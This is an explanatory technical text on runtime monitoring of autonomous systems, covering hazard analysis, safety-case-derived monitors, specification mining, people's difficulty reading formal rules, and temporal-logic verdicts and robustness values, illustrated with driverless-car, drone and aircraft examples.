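# Runtime detection of behavioural anomalies in autonomous systems

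## What a runtime monitor does, and the terms it needs

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it operates. The system may be a driverless car, a drone, a factory robot or a software agent that carries out tasks on a computer, and it acts without a person approving every step. A separate component, the runtime monitor, observes the system and issues a verdict or a score. The monitor reads a trace, which is a time-ordered record of states, inputs and actions. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, describe a runtime safety monitor as software that takes in events from the system, compares them with the expected behaviour and acts if the two differ. It may only write a line in a log, or it may change what the system does next.

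### Why testing before deployment is not enough

Engineers can check a system before release by formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of the system meets its requirements, and by testing, which runs the system or a simulation of it through chosen scenarios. Both rely on assumptions about the system's surroundings. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, point out that complete verification is often infeasible for such complex systems, and that simulated scenarios rest on simplified models. Even a correct proof holds only under its assumptions, which may not match the real surroundings. The white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), which concerns robots in hazardous places such as radioactive sites, calls this mismatch the "reality gap" and recommends checks during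 operation to complement those done before release.

Rare events make the problem worse. In aviation, as Fisher and colleagues note, the probability of a catastrophic failure typically has to stay below one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so nobody can establish such a figure before release by counting failures in test flights.

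In April 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled 3,791 taxis because their software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) that the recall followed severe weather in San Antonio, where one of the taxis entered an impassable flooded road. Waymo already had extensive driving experience by then, providing over half a million trips a week.

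Repairs also need to be monitored. Waymo issued another recall in December 2025 because its cars could pass school buses showing flashing red lights. The US road-safety regulator later opened a query into whether the software fix had worked, since most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every affected car had it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that its cars now behave much better around school buses and that it had received no citations since March 2026. Both sides rely on evidence from cars in service.

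Checking a system while it runs is in one respect easier than verification. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, contrasts it with model checking, a form of verification that explores every possible execution of a model. A monitor has to check only the current execution, and it can do so even where no reliable model exists, but its verdict covers only that execution up to the current point.

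### Rules, anomalies and danger

Suppose an automated car must keep a gap of at least 10 m to the car ahead. This rule is part of the car's specified behaviour, which is what the system must or may do, written so that someone can judge an execution against it. A deviation is any difference between the car's actual and specified behaviour. A violation is a deviation from an explicit rule, such as leaving a gap of only 8 m. If the car drifts slightly from its planned path and no rule limits drift, that is a deviation but not a violation.

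An anomaly is behaviour or input that is unusual compared with a reference set of normal operation, whether or not it breaks a rule. What counts as unusual depends on the reference set. If the recorded journeys come from a city where cars routinely bunch up, a gap of 8 m is a violation but not an anomaly. A lorry ahead with a sailing boat on its trailer may well be an anomaly, even though the car following it at 30 m violates nothing.

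Neither term refers to danger, for which safety engineers use the term "hazard". In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of environmental conditions. A loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, from a death to a failed mission. A hazard does not always lead to a loss. For example, a chemical plant may release toxic material on a day when the wind carries it away from the town. The definition separates the release, which designers can control, from the wind, which they cannot. For the car, the hazard is being too close to the vehicle ahead to stop in time, and the condition outside the designers' control is what that vehicle's driver does.

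Harm is unacceptable when its severity and probability exceed the limit that a safety analysis or the law sets for the system. The limit can be an absolute rate, like the aviation figure, or it can be relative to another system, and a car could meet one kind of limit but not the other. FAME's *Unreasonable risk* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated mobility, defines risk as unreasonable if occupants and other road users face more of it than they would from a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. This comparison applies within the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which its designers meant it to operate.

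*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard account of how systems fail. A fault, such as a programming mistake or a worn sensor, can cause an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's state. A failure occurs if the error spreads until it alters the service the system delivers, though many errors never spread that far.

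Under their definition, a service can also fail while complying with its specification, because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Leveson and Thomas similarly warn analysts that writing hazards down as deviations from specified functions assumes that those functions are safe. The 10 m rule shows how poorly a rule can match the actual danger.

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
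|---|---|---|
| **Within the rule** | The car follows 40 m behind on a clear road, and both cars hold the same moderate speed. | The car is 15 m behind at motorway speed when the car ahead brakes hard. |
| **Against the rule** | The car creeps along 4 m behind the next one in a queue at walking pace. | The car is 6 m behind at motorway speed and still closing. |

A monitor that checks only the rule raises an alarm in the queue but not at 15 m on the motorway, because the rule ignores speed, which affects stopping distance. The alarm in the queue is a nuisance alarm, meaning a correct alarm about a deviation that would have caused no unacceptable harm. In a false alarm, by contrast, the condition the monitor is built to detect is absent, as when a radar reports 8 m and the true gap is 14 m. The motorway gap is dangerous, so the lack of an alarm there is a missed detection if the monitor's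 job is to detect danger, but not if its job is only to detect gaps shorter than the rule allows.

Sarwar and colleagues use almost the same rule in a simulated cruise-control system. The car starts 95 m behind another car travelling at a steady 50 km/h. A faulty controller repeatedly commands acceleration, and the gap eventually falls below 10 m. A check of the current gap passes until that moment.

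The school-bus incidents show how much the danger can vary between violations of a single rule. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and in at least one, a student was crossing the road as the car moved off. A check of the gap, by contrast, detects nothing when a car heads into floodwater with a clear road ahead.

### The parts of a monitor

The work of a monitor falls into stages, and each stage hands something to the next. Real designs often merge some of them.

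Runtime monitoring begins with a specification, a set of conditions that a machine can check, derived from laws, standards and the results of hazard analysis. A simple condition is "The gap is at least 10 m at all times". In *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat write richer conditions for autonomous haulers in a quarry, as contracts that pair an assumption with a guarantee. One contract guarantees safe travel at 20 km/h on the assumption, among others, that braking, steering and obstacle detection show no deviation and that no obstacle stands within 10 m. Another, for loading and unloading, assumes that radio commands take at most 50 milliseconds. If a command takes longer, the guarantee no longer holds, even though no accident has happened yet. The remedy in their simulated quarry was to slow down and allow more time for stopping.

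Observation turns signals from the sensors, the controller and the machinery into a trace. Later stages cannot recover anything the trace leaves out. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's guidance page *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour* lists sensing, understanding, deciding, acting and infrastructure as places where deviations can arise. A monitor that reads only the final steering and braking commands will struggle to distinguish a misread road from a bad decision. Observation can also take place deep inside the system. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* recommends a simple, analysable "governor" that checks the output of a machine-learning component before that output can move anything.

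The check receives the trace and the specification and outputs a verdict or a score. Bollig allows three verdicts (satisfied, violated and undecided) because the monitor has data from only the beginning of an execution. For the gap rule, one true reading below 10 m makes the verdict permanently "violated". Without such a reading, the verdict stays "undecided" while the journey continues, however many good readings arrive. Many checks used in practice are simpler. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey with 34 respondents on this question, the most common method was checking that variables stay within their ranges (29%), ahead of monitoring the requirements themselves (21%).

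The next stage is the judgement of harm. It takes the verdict and its context, such as the speeds of both cars, and passes on an estimate of whether the situation could lead to unacceptable harm. A simple monitor has no separate component for this stage, because whoever chose the figure of 10 m made the judgement once, for all speeds and weather conditions.

The alarm stage sends a signal to a person or another part of the system if that estimate exceeds a threshold. The response to this signal may be a message to an operator or a switch to a fallback, which is a simpler or more cautious behaviour such as slowing to a stop. If the added component itself changes the system's commands, it is performing runtime enforcement. Sarwar and colleagues place such an enforcer between the faulty controller and the simulated car. It delays one acceleration command, suppresses another while the gap is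 still 79 m, and later inserts a command to decelerate, and the gap stays above 10 m.

Most developers appear to rely on people at this stage. In the same survey, the most common way of handling violations was to notify a human operator (30%), followed by handing control to the operator (20%). These percentages are probably shares of answers, not of respondents, because respondents could choose several answers and all the figures add up to about 100. This reliance on people may not suit highly autonomous systems, for which Fisher and colleagues expect that no operator will be able to make decisions quickly and directly.

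### A system that checks its own limits

Fisher and colleagues propose an architecture that places the monitor and its response inside the system. They start from certification, in which an independent body determines that a system complies with the regulations. Certification usually assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and will not change over the system's life. Parts wear out and surroundings change, so these assumptions stop being true. The operator could recall the system and have it certified again, but this would interrupt its work unnecessarily if the change did not affect safety.

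Their answer is self-certification, in which the system assesses whether it is still within the bounds under which the regulator certified it. It does not grant itself a new certificate. A forerunner of this idea is the computer scientist John Rushby's "runtime certification". According to *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015), he wanted to perform part of the certification during operation.

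A central software agent makes the high-level decisions. It uses a self model, which describes the system's components and how each should behave, and a separate safety model, which holds the limits and assumptions from the certification documents. Two further models cover the system's tasks and its interactions with people. Keeping the safety model separate is useful because the self model has to change whenever a part wears or breaks, and such damage should not change what counts as safe without anyone noticing.

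The worked example is a drone that must send its flight status to the user at least once per second. The self model contains the formula

working(antenna) ⇔ send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user)

which means that the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send to the user and receive from the user. Now the drone's health monitoring reports damage to the antenna. The self model changes accordingly, and the agent acquires the belief that the antenna does not work. A runtime monitor attached to the safety model infers that the drone cannot send, so that the once-per-second requirement must fail, and it reports a safety-critical communication failure to the agent. The agent then weighs the severity. Perhaps only reception has failed, and the status messages still go out. Perhaps another component can take over. In the worst case the drone makes an emergency landing.

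The monitor's inference is stronger than the formula allows. If the antenna does not work, the formula implies only that sending or receiving has failed, not which one. The first alarm is therefore a cautious reading that the agent may have to correct, which is a good reason to keep the check separate from the judgement of harm. Fisher and colleagues present the architecture as a design proposal and report no trial of it. They expect to write the first monitors by hand, because safety documents are too large and informal for automatic extraction.

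Self-checking also misses some faults. If a sensor that should deliver 20 updates a second drops to 10, the agent can use its self model to detect the fault at once. Twenty wrong readings a second are harder to detect, because the agent can recognise the problem only if its self model includes what the data should look like. If a radar reads 3 m too long, it shows 11 m when the true gap is 8 m, and a monitor using that radar finds the rule satisfied.

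Bollig defines the limit precisely with a set of small artificial systems in which the observer cannot see the error itself. In one, a distinctive signal follows every error within a fixed number of steps, so the observer can infer that the error occurred. In another, the visible signals are identical with and without the error, so no monitor that reads only those signals can detect it. In a third, the signals always reveal the error eventually, but the delay has no upper bound. For a car, this also counts as a missed detection, because the alarm could come too late to prevent a crash.

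A second, independent sensor can reveal some otherwise invisible errors. It helps less when both sensors share a weakness, because faults with a common cause generally produce errors that the detection mechanism cannot distinguish, as Avižienis and colleagues observe. A monitor can share faults with the system it checks in the same way. Adding sensors does not fix a gap in the safety model, which contains only the limits that somebody wrote down. If nobody wrote a limit for standing water on a fast road, a car could drive into the water while passing all of its own checks.

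## Where the specified behaviour comes from

The rules a monitor needs seldom exist in a usable form. A traffic law may require a "safe distance", but a monitor needs a named signal, a limit and often a deadline. Engineers can derive these from a hazard analysis or a safety argument, or have software learn rules from recordings. These methods can produce very different rules for the same car.

### From hazards to monitors

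Leveson and Thomas's definition of a hazard comes from STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of component failures. A controller is anything that issues commands, such as a driver or a braking computer, and each command is a control action. Analysts first list the losses and hazards, then diagram the controllers, the commands each one sends and the feedback it receives.

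Analysts next look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. As *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains, they consider four situations for every command: it is missing, it is present and causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong duration. They do not yet ask why this would happen or whether an existing safeguard would prevent it. They work out the causes later, in loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe control action could arise.

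Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, follow these steps all the way to monitors for a simulated emergency braking system. The system uses radar and a camera to estimate the distance and relative speed of the "most important object", which may be the car ahead or a pedestrian who steps out. It warns the driver first, then brakes partially in two stages, then brakes fully. One of the hazards is an unsafe distance to that object. For the braking command, the analysis produced these unsafe control actions, among others:

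| Problem with the command | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Missing | The system does not brake although the object is approaching and it has detected an imminent collision. |
| Present | The system brakes unexpectedly when no collision is imminent and the object is at a safe distance. |
| Wrong time | The system brakes late, when the distance is already less than the safe one. |
| Wrong duration | The system does not brake for long enough to deal with an imminent collision. |

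Each unsafe control action leads to a constraint on the controller. For example, if the unsafe action is a failure to command braking, the constraint is that the system must brake when it detects an imminent collision with an approaching object. This constraint does not cover a pedestrian whom the sensors fail to detect, so detection needs a separate rule.

Loss scenarios lead to more specific rules. In one scenario, the braking system brakes and should send a status signal to the speed controller, which should then release the throttle. The throttle stays on, so the car brakes and accelerates at once, and the strain may make the brakes fail. Gautham and colleagues consider three causes and write a rule to detect each:

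- The speed controller's algorithm may be wrong. Whenever the status signal shows any level of braking, the throttle must be released.
- Messages may arrive late. The time between two successive messages on the car's internal network must stay below a set limit.
- The braking system may fail to update its status. Whenever deceleration exceeds a set limit, the status signal must show braking.

These rules belong in different parts of the car. A functional monitor checks a controller's behaviour, for example by comparing its inputs with its outputs. A network monitor checks the timing and integrity of messages, and a data monitor checks the signals from sensors and actuators.

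To test the monitors, Gautham and colleagues injected two hazards into the simulation. They first corrupted the status signal inside the braking controller. The speed controller kept the throttle on, and after 4 seconds the gap had fallen to 1.9 m, below the 2.4 m minimum. The functional monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before the gap became unsafe. The network monitor and the functional monitor at the speed controller detected nothing, because messages arrived on time and the speed controller responded properly to the status it received.

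The other hazard was an attack in which a malicious device sent extra messages over the network and delayed the distance and speed data going to the braking controller. The network monitor detected the attack first. The functional monitor at the braking controller detected it later, using a rule that the car must be slowing down whenever the time to collision is shorter than the time the car needs to stop.

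Both results support placing monitors close to where faults begin. They are weaker evidence that the analysis finds the faults that matter, because the rules and the injected hazards came from the same loss scenarios. Injecting faults the analysts had not thought of would have been a harder test.

A thorough analysis also takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system whose 5 components and 20 control actions can generate 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive, dependent on experts, and used mainly in safety-critical fields such as aviation.

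According to *RL-STPA* (2026), the steps map clearly onto engineered components, but analysts have to reinterpret them for a neural network that has learned its control policy through trial and error. In the braking example, an engineer can read the speed controller's code and find that the instruction to release the throttle is missing. A neural network has no such code to read, so finding the cause would be much harder, although the rule about the throttle would still work because it refers only to inputs and outputs.

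### From the safety case to monitors

Before a safety-critical system goes into service, its developers may write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to operate in a defined setting. The argument relies on predictions, some of which may be wrong. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) derive monitors from the ways the argument could fail.

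Engineers go through the safety case and ask what could happen during operation to defeat each claim, assumption or piece of evidence. Each answer consists of a challenge claim, which would undermine the argument if true, and the counter-evidence that would support that challenge. The engineers then decide what to monitor, which criterion to judge it by, and what trigger will count as counter-evidence.

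Their main example is the object detector in an autonomous car. The safety case includes the claim that it meets a particular safety requirement, and test results support this claim. The challenge is that the detector might not meet the requirement on the road. The monitor therefore counts missed pedestrian detections across the whole fleet. The criterion is the number of misses per 1,000 miles, and the trigger is a rate 10% above the one in the test results.

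This trigger is deliberately early. The system did comfortably better in the tests than required, so a miss rate 10% worse than the test result is still acceptable, but it casts doubt on the test evidence. For example, if the requirement allows 5 misses per 1,000 miles and the tests showed 2, the trigger is 2.2.

With these invented figures, a single stretch of 1,000 miles with three misses would set off the trigger, perhaps by chance. If misses occur independently, it takes roughly 400 of them, or 200,000 miles, to distinguish a 10% increase from ordinary variation with reasonable confidence. A large fleet covers that distance quickly, while a single car takes much longer. Misses are also hard to count, because a detector that fails to detect a pedestrian leaves no record of the failure. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy say that each monitor needs a way to obtain its data. This one might use a second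 sensor or human review of recordings.

The same method produces a varied set of monitors:

| Counter-evidence | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor detection on the road | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | Rate more than 10% above the test results |
| Unexpected surroundings | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar features | Images outside the test distribution |
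| Overdue maintenance | Camera calibration | Time since last calibration | More than 6 months |
| Changed software | Version number | Change to the object-detection software | An unapproved version is running |

None of these triggers shows that a car is about to hit someone. The check on camera images is an anomaly detector. The calibration check could be an entry in a garage's records, since Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also count procedures like this as runtime monitors.

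A trigger therefore starts an investigation. Engineers may be able to rebut the counter-evidence, for instance by showing that other sensors make up for the missed detections, or that the misses came from conditions unlikely to recur. If they cannot, the operator may have to limit the cars' speed, keep them out of certain places or take the fleet off the road. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also allow the rebuttal that no significant incidents have occurred. This rebuttal is weak when accidents are rare, because a fleet can fail to detect many pedestrians before one is in its path. The method still needs trials, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list case studies by independent engineers as future work.

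Fifteen years earlier, Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, had proposed using an assurance case, which extends the safety case to other critical properties such as security, as a source of things to monitor. He writes its elements as theorems:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

The design S provably satisfies the requirement R as long as the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. Monitors can check some of these assumptions while the system runs, and software can generate those monitors because the assumptions are already written in a formal language.

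As with the quarry haulers' contracts, a false assumption does not necessarily mean danger. For example, a proof of a car's stopping distance that assumes a dry road no longer applies on a wet one, but the car is not about to hit anything if the road ahead is empty. Rushby therefore suggests responses ranging from logging the violation to starting a repair.

His proposal suits assumptions that software can check from moment to moment. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy cover a wider range, including the quality of the evidence. If a garage fits a new sensor, for example, the tests may no longer represent the car. Their approach is slower, since fleet statistics and change reports come too late to stop a car mid-manoeuvre.

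Some assumptions cannot be checked directly. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements after the unit that supplied its motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart algorithm assumed that at most one would be faulty. Monitoring that assumption would have required a reliable way to tell which accelerometers were faulty, which Rushby considers infeasible in this case.

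### Choosing the level of a rule

Even a rule that is easy to check may miss serious problems. Rushby sees little benefit in monitoring the low-level requirements of certified aircraft software, because such software almost always meets them. The serious problems tend to arise while each unit still meets its own requirements.

He gives the example of an Airbus A340 that was flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 when two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the transfer of fuel, and the one in control, which the system had judged the healthier, could not send its commands to the pumps. The backup did not take over because it was designed to do so only if both computers failed. The requirements were faulty, so a monitor that checked the system against them would have found nothing wrong. A higher-level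 rule, such as "the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour", could have revealed the problem.

*A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, arranges rules for autonomous aircraft in five levels. The lowest three follow existing guidelines for developing civil aircraft, and the paper adds the top two, mission and operation, for autonomy.

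| Level | Subject of the check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A single element, such as a sensor | The lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, produces a value every second. |
| System | Several related items | Acceleration readings over one second match the change in velocity. |
| Aircraft | Outputs of several systems | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second. |
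| Mission | Progress towards the objective | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G. |
| Operation | The limits within which missions are allowed | If an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 seconds. |

The higher levels are usually closer to harm. Schirmer and colleagues describe a drone that may fail and crash once every thousand hours. This aircraft would count as unsafe under certification, but the operation may be safe if the drone flies only over unpopulated areas. An alarm about the drone's motor therefore matters less over a field than over a street.

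Low-level rules give earlier warnings. In the emergency braking simulation, the monitor at the faulty controller gave a warning before the gap became unsafe, whereas a rule about the gap itself would have detected the problem only once the gap was unsafe. A designer who wants both early warnings and relevant ones needs rules at several levels.

### Learning rules from recordings

Writing all these rules by hand is slow, and engineers may not understand the system well enough to do it. Specification mining automatically extracts rules from recorded behaviour. *Survey of Signal Temporal Logic Specification Mining* (Fan and Kong) reviews 14 papers published since 2020 on mining rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing how measured signals change over time.

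Template-based mining starts with a rule with a blank, such as "the gap is always at least c metres", and looks for a suitable value of c. Template-free mining also searches for the form of the rule, which is more flexible but takes more computation and tends to give rules that are harder to interpret. Most of the reviewed methods are passive, meaning they work from existing recordings. Active methods choose new inputs for the system and observe what it does.

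If the template for the gap is fitted to a set of city journeys in which the smallest gap was 6 m, the strictest rule that fits every journey has c = 6. A car following 7 m behind another at motorway speed is in great danger but satisfies this rule. If someone adds a journey in which the gap fell to 4 m, c drops to 4, so bad driving in the recordings makes the rule more permissive.

A mined rule summarises the recordings, and it contains no information about harm unless someone adds it. For example, some Waymo taxis passed stopped school buses, so a rule that fits all of those taxis' journeys could not require them to stop for every such bus.

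One way to supply the missing information is to label the recordings. In 11 of the 14 papers in Fan and Kong's survey, the method is supervised, so it learns a rule that separates examples with different labels. If the labels are "safe" and "unsafe", the rule will relate to safety. But a person or another program must first judge which examples are unsafe, and the recordings must contain enough unsafe behaviour to learn from.

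Engineers can also write the safety rule themselves and use mining only to find a threshold for it. Schirmer and colleagues describe work at Toyota that uses simulations to search for violations of a given rule. The search is guided by the robustness value, which measures how far a trace is from violating the rule. A modified version of the search can find thresholds, such as the highest speed at which a car still keeps a safe distance. These thresholds depend on the simulator, but at least someone chose the underlying rule for safety reasons.

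Rushby proposes mining for a different purpose. Critical software undergoes very thorough testing, so a tool can record which conditions always held during the tests, and a monitor can detect departures from them. He points out that a departure may be a real error or a situation that the tests did not include. If an untested situation is more likely, he recommends logging the event and leaving the system alone.

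An incident in May 1997 supports his caution. The pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a major upset, and the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The reading was correct, but the display system had a built-in limit that treated such a rate as implausible. The system reset itself, and the displays went blank when the pilots most needed them. Engineers had set the limit by hand, but one mined from ordinary flights would have had the same weakness.

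### Missing rules, conflicting rules and misread rules

None of these methods guarantees a complete rulebook. In the autonomous vehicle guidance *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, Gadd warns that an incomplete rulebook leads the vehicle into scenarios its designers did not account for. Replacing the rules with learned behaviour can leave the same gap, because the training data may lack those scenarios or differ from conditions on the road.

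Adding rules can create conflicts between them. Suppose a drone must land within 30 seconds when an emergency helicopter appears, and must also stay out of a certain region. On most flights it can obey both rules, but if the only landing site within reach lies inside the region, it has to break one, and the monitor will report a violation either way. Someone has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

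Such conflicts are hard to find. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficient consistency checking for sets of STL requirements as an important open problem. A basic satisfiability check determines whether at least one possible trace obeys every rule. The drone's rules would pass, since many flights obey both. To find the conflict, engineers would also have to describe the situations in which the drone must be able to comply.

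Translation into formal language can also introduce mistakes. Engineers now sometimes use large language models for this task, but according to the same paper, the models make errors and need careful human supervision. Supervision works only if people can tell what a formal rule permits, and experiments suggest that they often cannot.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL rule that limited how one team could move. They had to decide whether the rule was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed it would win, whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether it allowed a losing plan.

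On average, participants answered 45% of 30 questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules in the question pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake for a safety reviewer.

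Presenting the rules in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed formal rules were easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve people's performance by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten rules for a similar game, with only two possible answers. A control group simply answered. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a rule before calling it valid, or one losing route that obeyed it before calling it invalid. One of these two groups also received automatic feedback on whether its routes obeyed the rule.

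| Group | Mean score ± standard deviation | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The overall score was 65% ± 15%, and scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Drawing routes took much longer and had no clear benefit. The improvement on the earlier 45% is hard to interpret because guessing between two answers gives 50%. Hurley and colleagues also left out eight participants who gave up, so the scores cover only people who kept trying.

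Both studies used simple games, and many participants were new to formal logic. Professional engineers who know their system may do better, especially with practice over more than one session. But training does not remove the problem entirely. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a two-year study of learners and researchers, found several misconceptions about a related logic.

The routes that participants drew suggest one reason for their mistakes. When a rule allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but they looked at winning routes. Drawing three good routes does not rule out a bad one, and a single bad route that obeys the rule is enough to show that the rule allows a loss.

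One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help by generating varied traces that only just satisfy a rule. If the rule is that a car must keep a gap of at least 10 m, the software could show the reviewer a car 10.1 m behind another at motorway speed.

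## Checking a running system against formal rules

A program can check a rule only if the rule has one fixed meaning. Temporal logic gives rules a fixed meaning by adding time operators to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic.

### From a rule to a program

The smallest part of a rule is a statement that is true or false at a single moment, such as "the gap is at least 10 m". Three operators connect such statements over time:

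- "Always p", or G p, is true if p holds now and at every later moment.
- "Eventually p", or F p, is true if p holds now or at some later moment.
- "p until q", or p U q, is true if q holds now or later and p holds at every moment before that.

An operator can have a time limit, so F[0,5] p means p holds at some moment within the next 5 seconds. Engineers can also nest operators. For example, G(p → F[0,5] q) means that whenever p holds, q holds within 5 seconds.

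A driverless car that has stopped for a school bus must stay stopped until the bus's red lights go off. The monitor for this rule is a small program that runs once for each new entry in the trace. It starts in a waiting state. If the lights are off, it reports that the rule is satisfied and finishes. If the lights are still flashing and the car is moving, it reports a violation and finishes. Otherwise it keeps waiting. It needs to store only its current state, however long the bus is stopped.

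Tools can generate such programs automatically. They split the rule into its parts, give each operator a small memory, and update the parts from the innermost outwards whenever a new reading arrives.

### Three verdicts, and rules that never get one

While the car waits behind the bus, the verdict is "undecided", as in Bollig's scheme. A final verdict must hold however the execution continues, so the verdict is "satisfied" only if every continuation satisfies the rule and "violated" only if every continuation violates it. Otherwise, it remains "undecided".

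Some rules can reach only one of the two final verdicts, and some can reach neither:

| Rule | Satisfied for good? | Violated for good? |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is always at least 10 m. | Never | At the first reading below 10 m |
| The drone eventually reaches its base. | On arrival | Never |
| The car stays stopped until the lights go off. | When the lights go off | If the car moves first |
| The fuel pumps always eventually run again. | Never | Never |
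| The fuel pumps always run again within an hour. | Never | After an hour without running |

No finite trace can settle the fourth rule, G F (pumps run). Pumps that have been off for ten hours could still start and keep running, which would satisfy the rule, and pumps that have run every minute for ten hours could still stop forever, which would violate it. A monitor for this rule would therefore always report "undecided".

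A rule is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still lead to a final verdict. The fourth rule fails this test, and the fifth passes because it has a deadline. Rushby's proposed check on the Airbus fuel pumps, "at least once per hour", also has a deadline. A monitorable rule may still never receive a final verdict. For example, the gap rule never receives one if the car always keeps its distance.

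Because recordings end, the monitor needs a convention for evaluating rules that refer to the future. In *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schirmer (2025) takes "eventually" to mean before the recording ends and "always" to mean until it ends, but warns that the results can be unintuitive. Under this convention, the fourth rule depends only on whether the pumps are running in the last entry. A flight would fail if the pumps worked perfectly but stopped one second before the recording ended, and would pass if they ran only in the final second.

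### The robustness value

A true-or-false verdict treats a gap of 10.1 m the same as a gap of 40 m. Signal temporal logic (STL) can distinguish them because its smallest statements compare a measured quantity with a limit, and its robustness value uses the distance from that limit. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) gives the example of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. One run stays just below the limit and scores +0.048, while another overshoots it and scores −0.198.

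The value of a complex rule comes from the values of its parts. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of rule φ at time t, the definitions are:

| Rule | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x > c | x(t) − c |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
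| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest value, over t′ between t + a and t + b, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), the smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to but not including t′) |

"Always" takes the minimum score over time, because one violation breaks the rule, while "eventually" takes the maximum, because the condition only has to hold once. The trace satisfies the rule if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. A result of zero is ambiguous because the rule and its negation both score zero, so each tool needs a convention for that case.

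Suppose a car measures its gap once a second and records 14, 12, 9 and 11 m. Two possible rules are "always at least 10 m" and "any dip below 10 m ends within 1 s", the second of which is written formally as G(gap < 10 → F[0,1] gap ≥ 10).

| Time | Gap | Margin over 10 m | Best margin now or 1 s later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 14 m | +4 | +4 |
| 1 s | 12 m | +2 | +2 |
| 2 s | 9 m | −1 | +1 |
| 3 s | 11 m | +1 | at least +1 |

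The first rule's robustness is the smallest number in the third column, which is −1. The second rule's robustness is the smallest number in the last column, which is +1. The next reading cannot lower the last entry in that column, because that entry already includes the margin of +1 at 3 s.

The same dip therefore violates one rule but not the other. Neither formula is wrong as logic, so choosing between them requires judging how dangerous a short dip is. There are good reasons to tolerate some short dips. Schirmer cites the aviation guidance ARP6539, which recommends monitors that can cope with signals briefly crossing their thresholds, such as a sudden false jump in a satellite position, when this does not compromise safety.

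The tolerant rule also permits more than its author may have intended. If the third reading were 1 m instead of 9 m, the robustness would still be +1, because the good reading after it sets the maximum. A second rule, such as "never below 6 m", would flag the 1 m reading. Because the sampling rate is low, the gap could also be below 10 m for nearly all of the two seconds between the readings of 12 m and 11 m without causing the monitor to report a violation.

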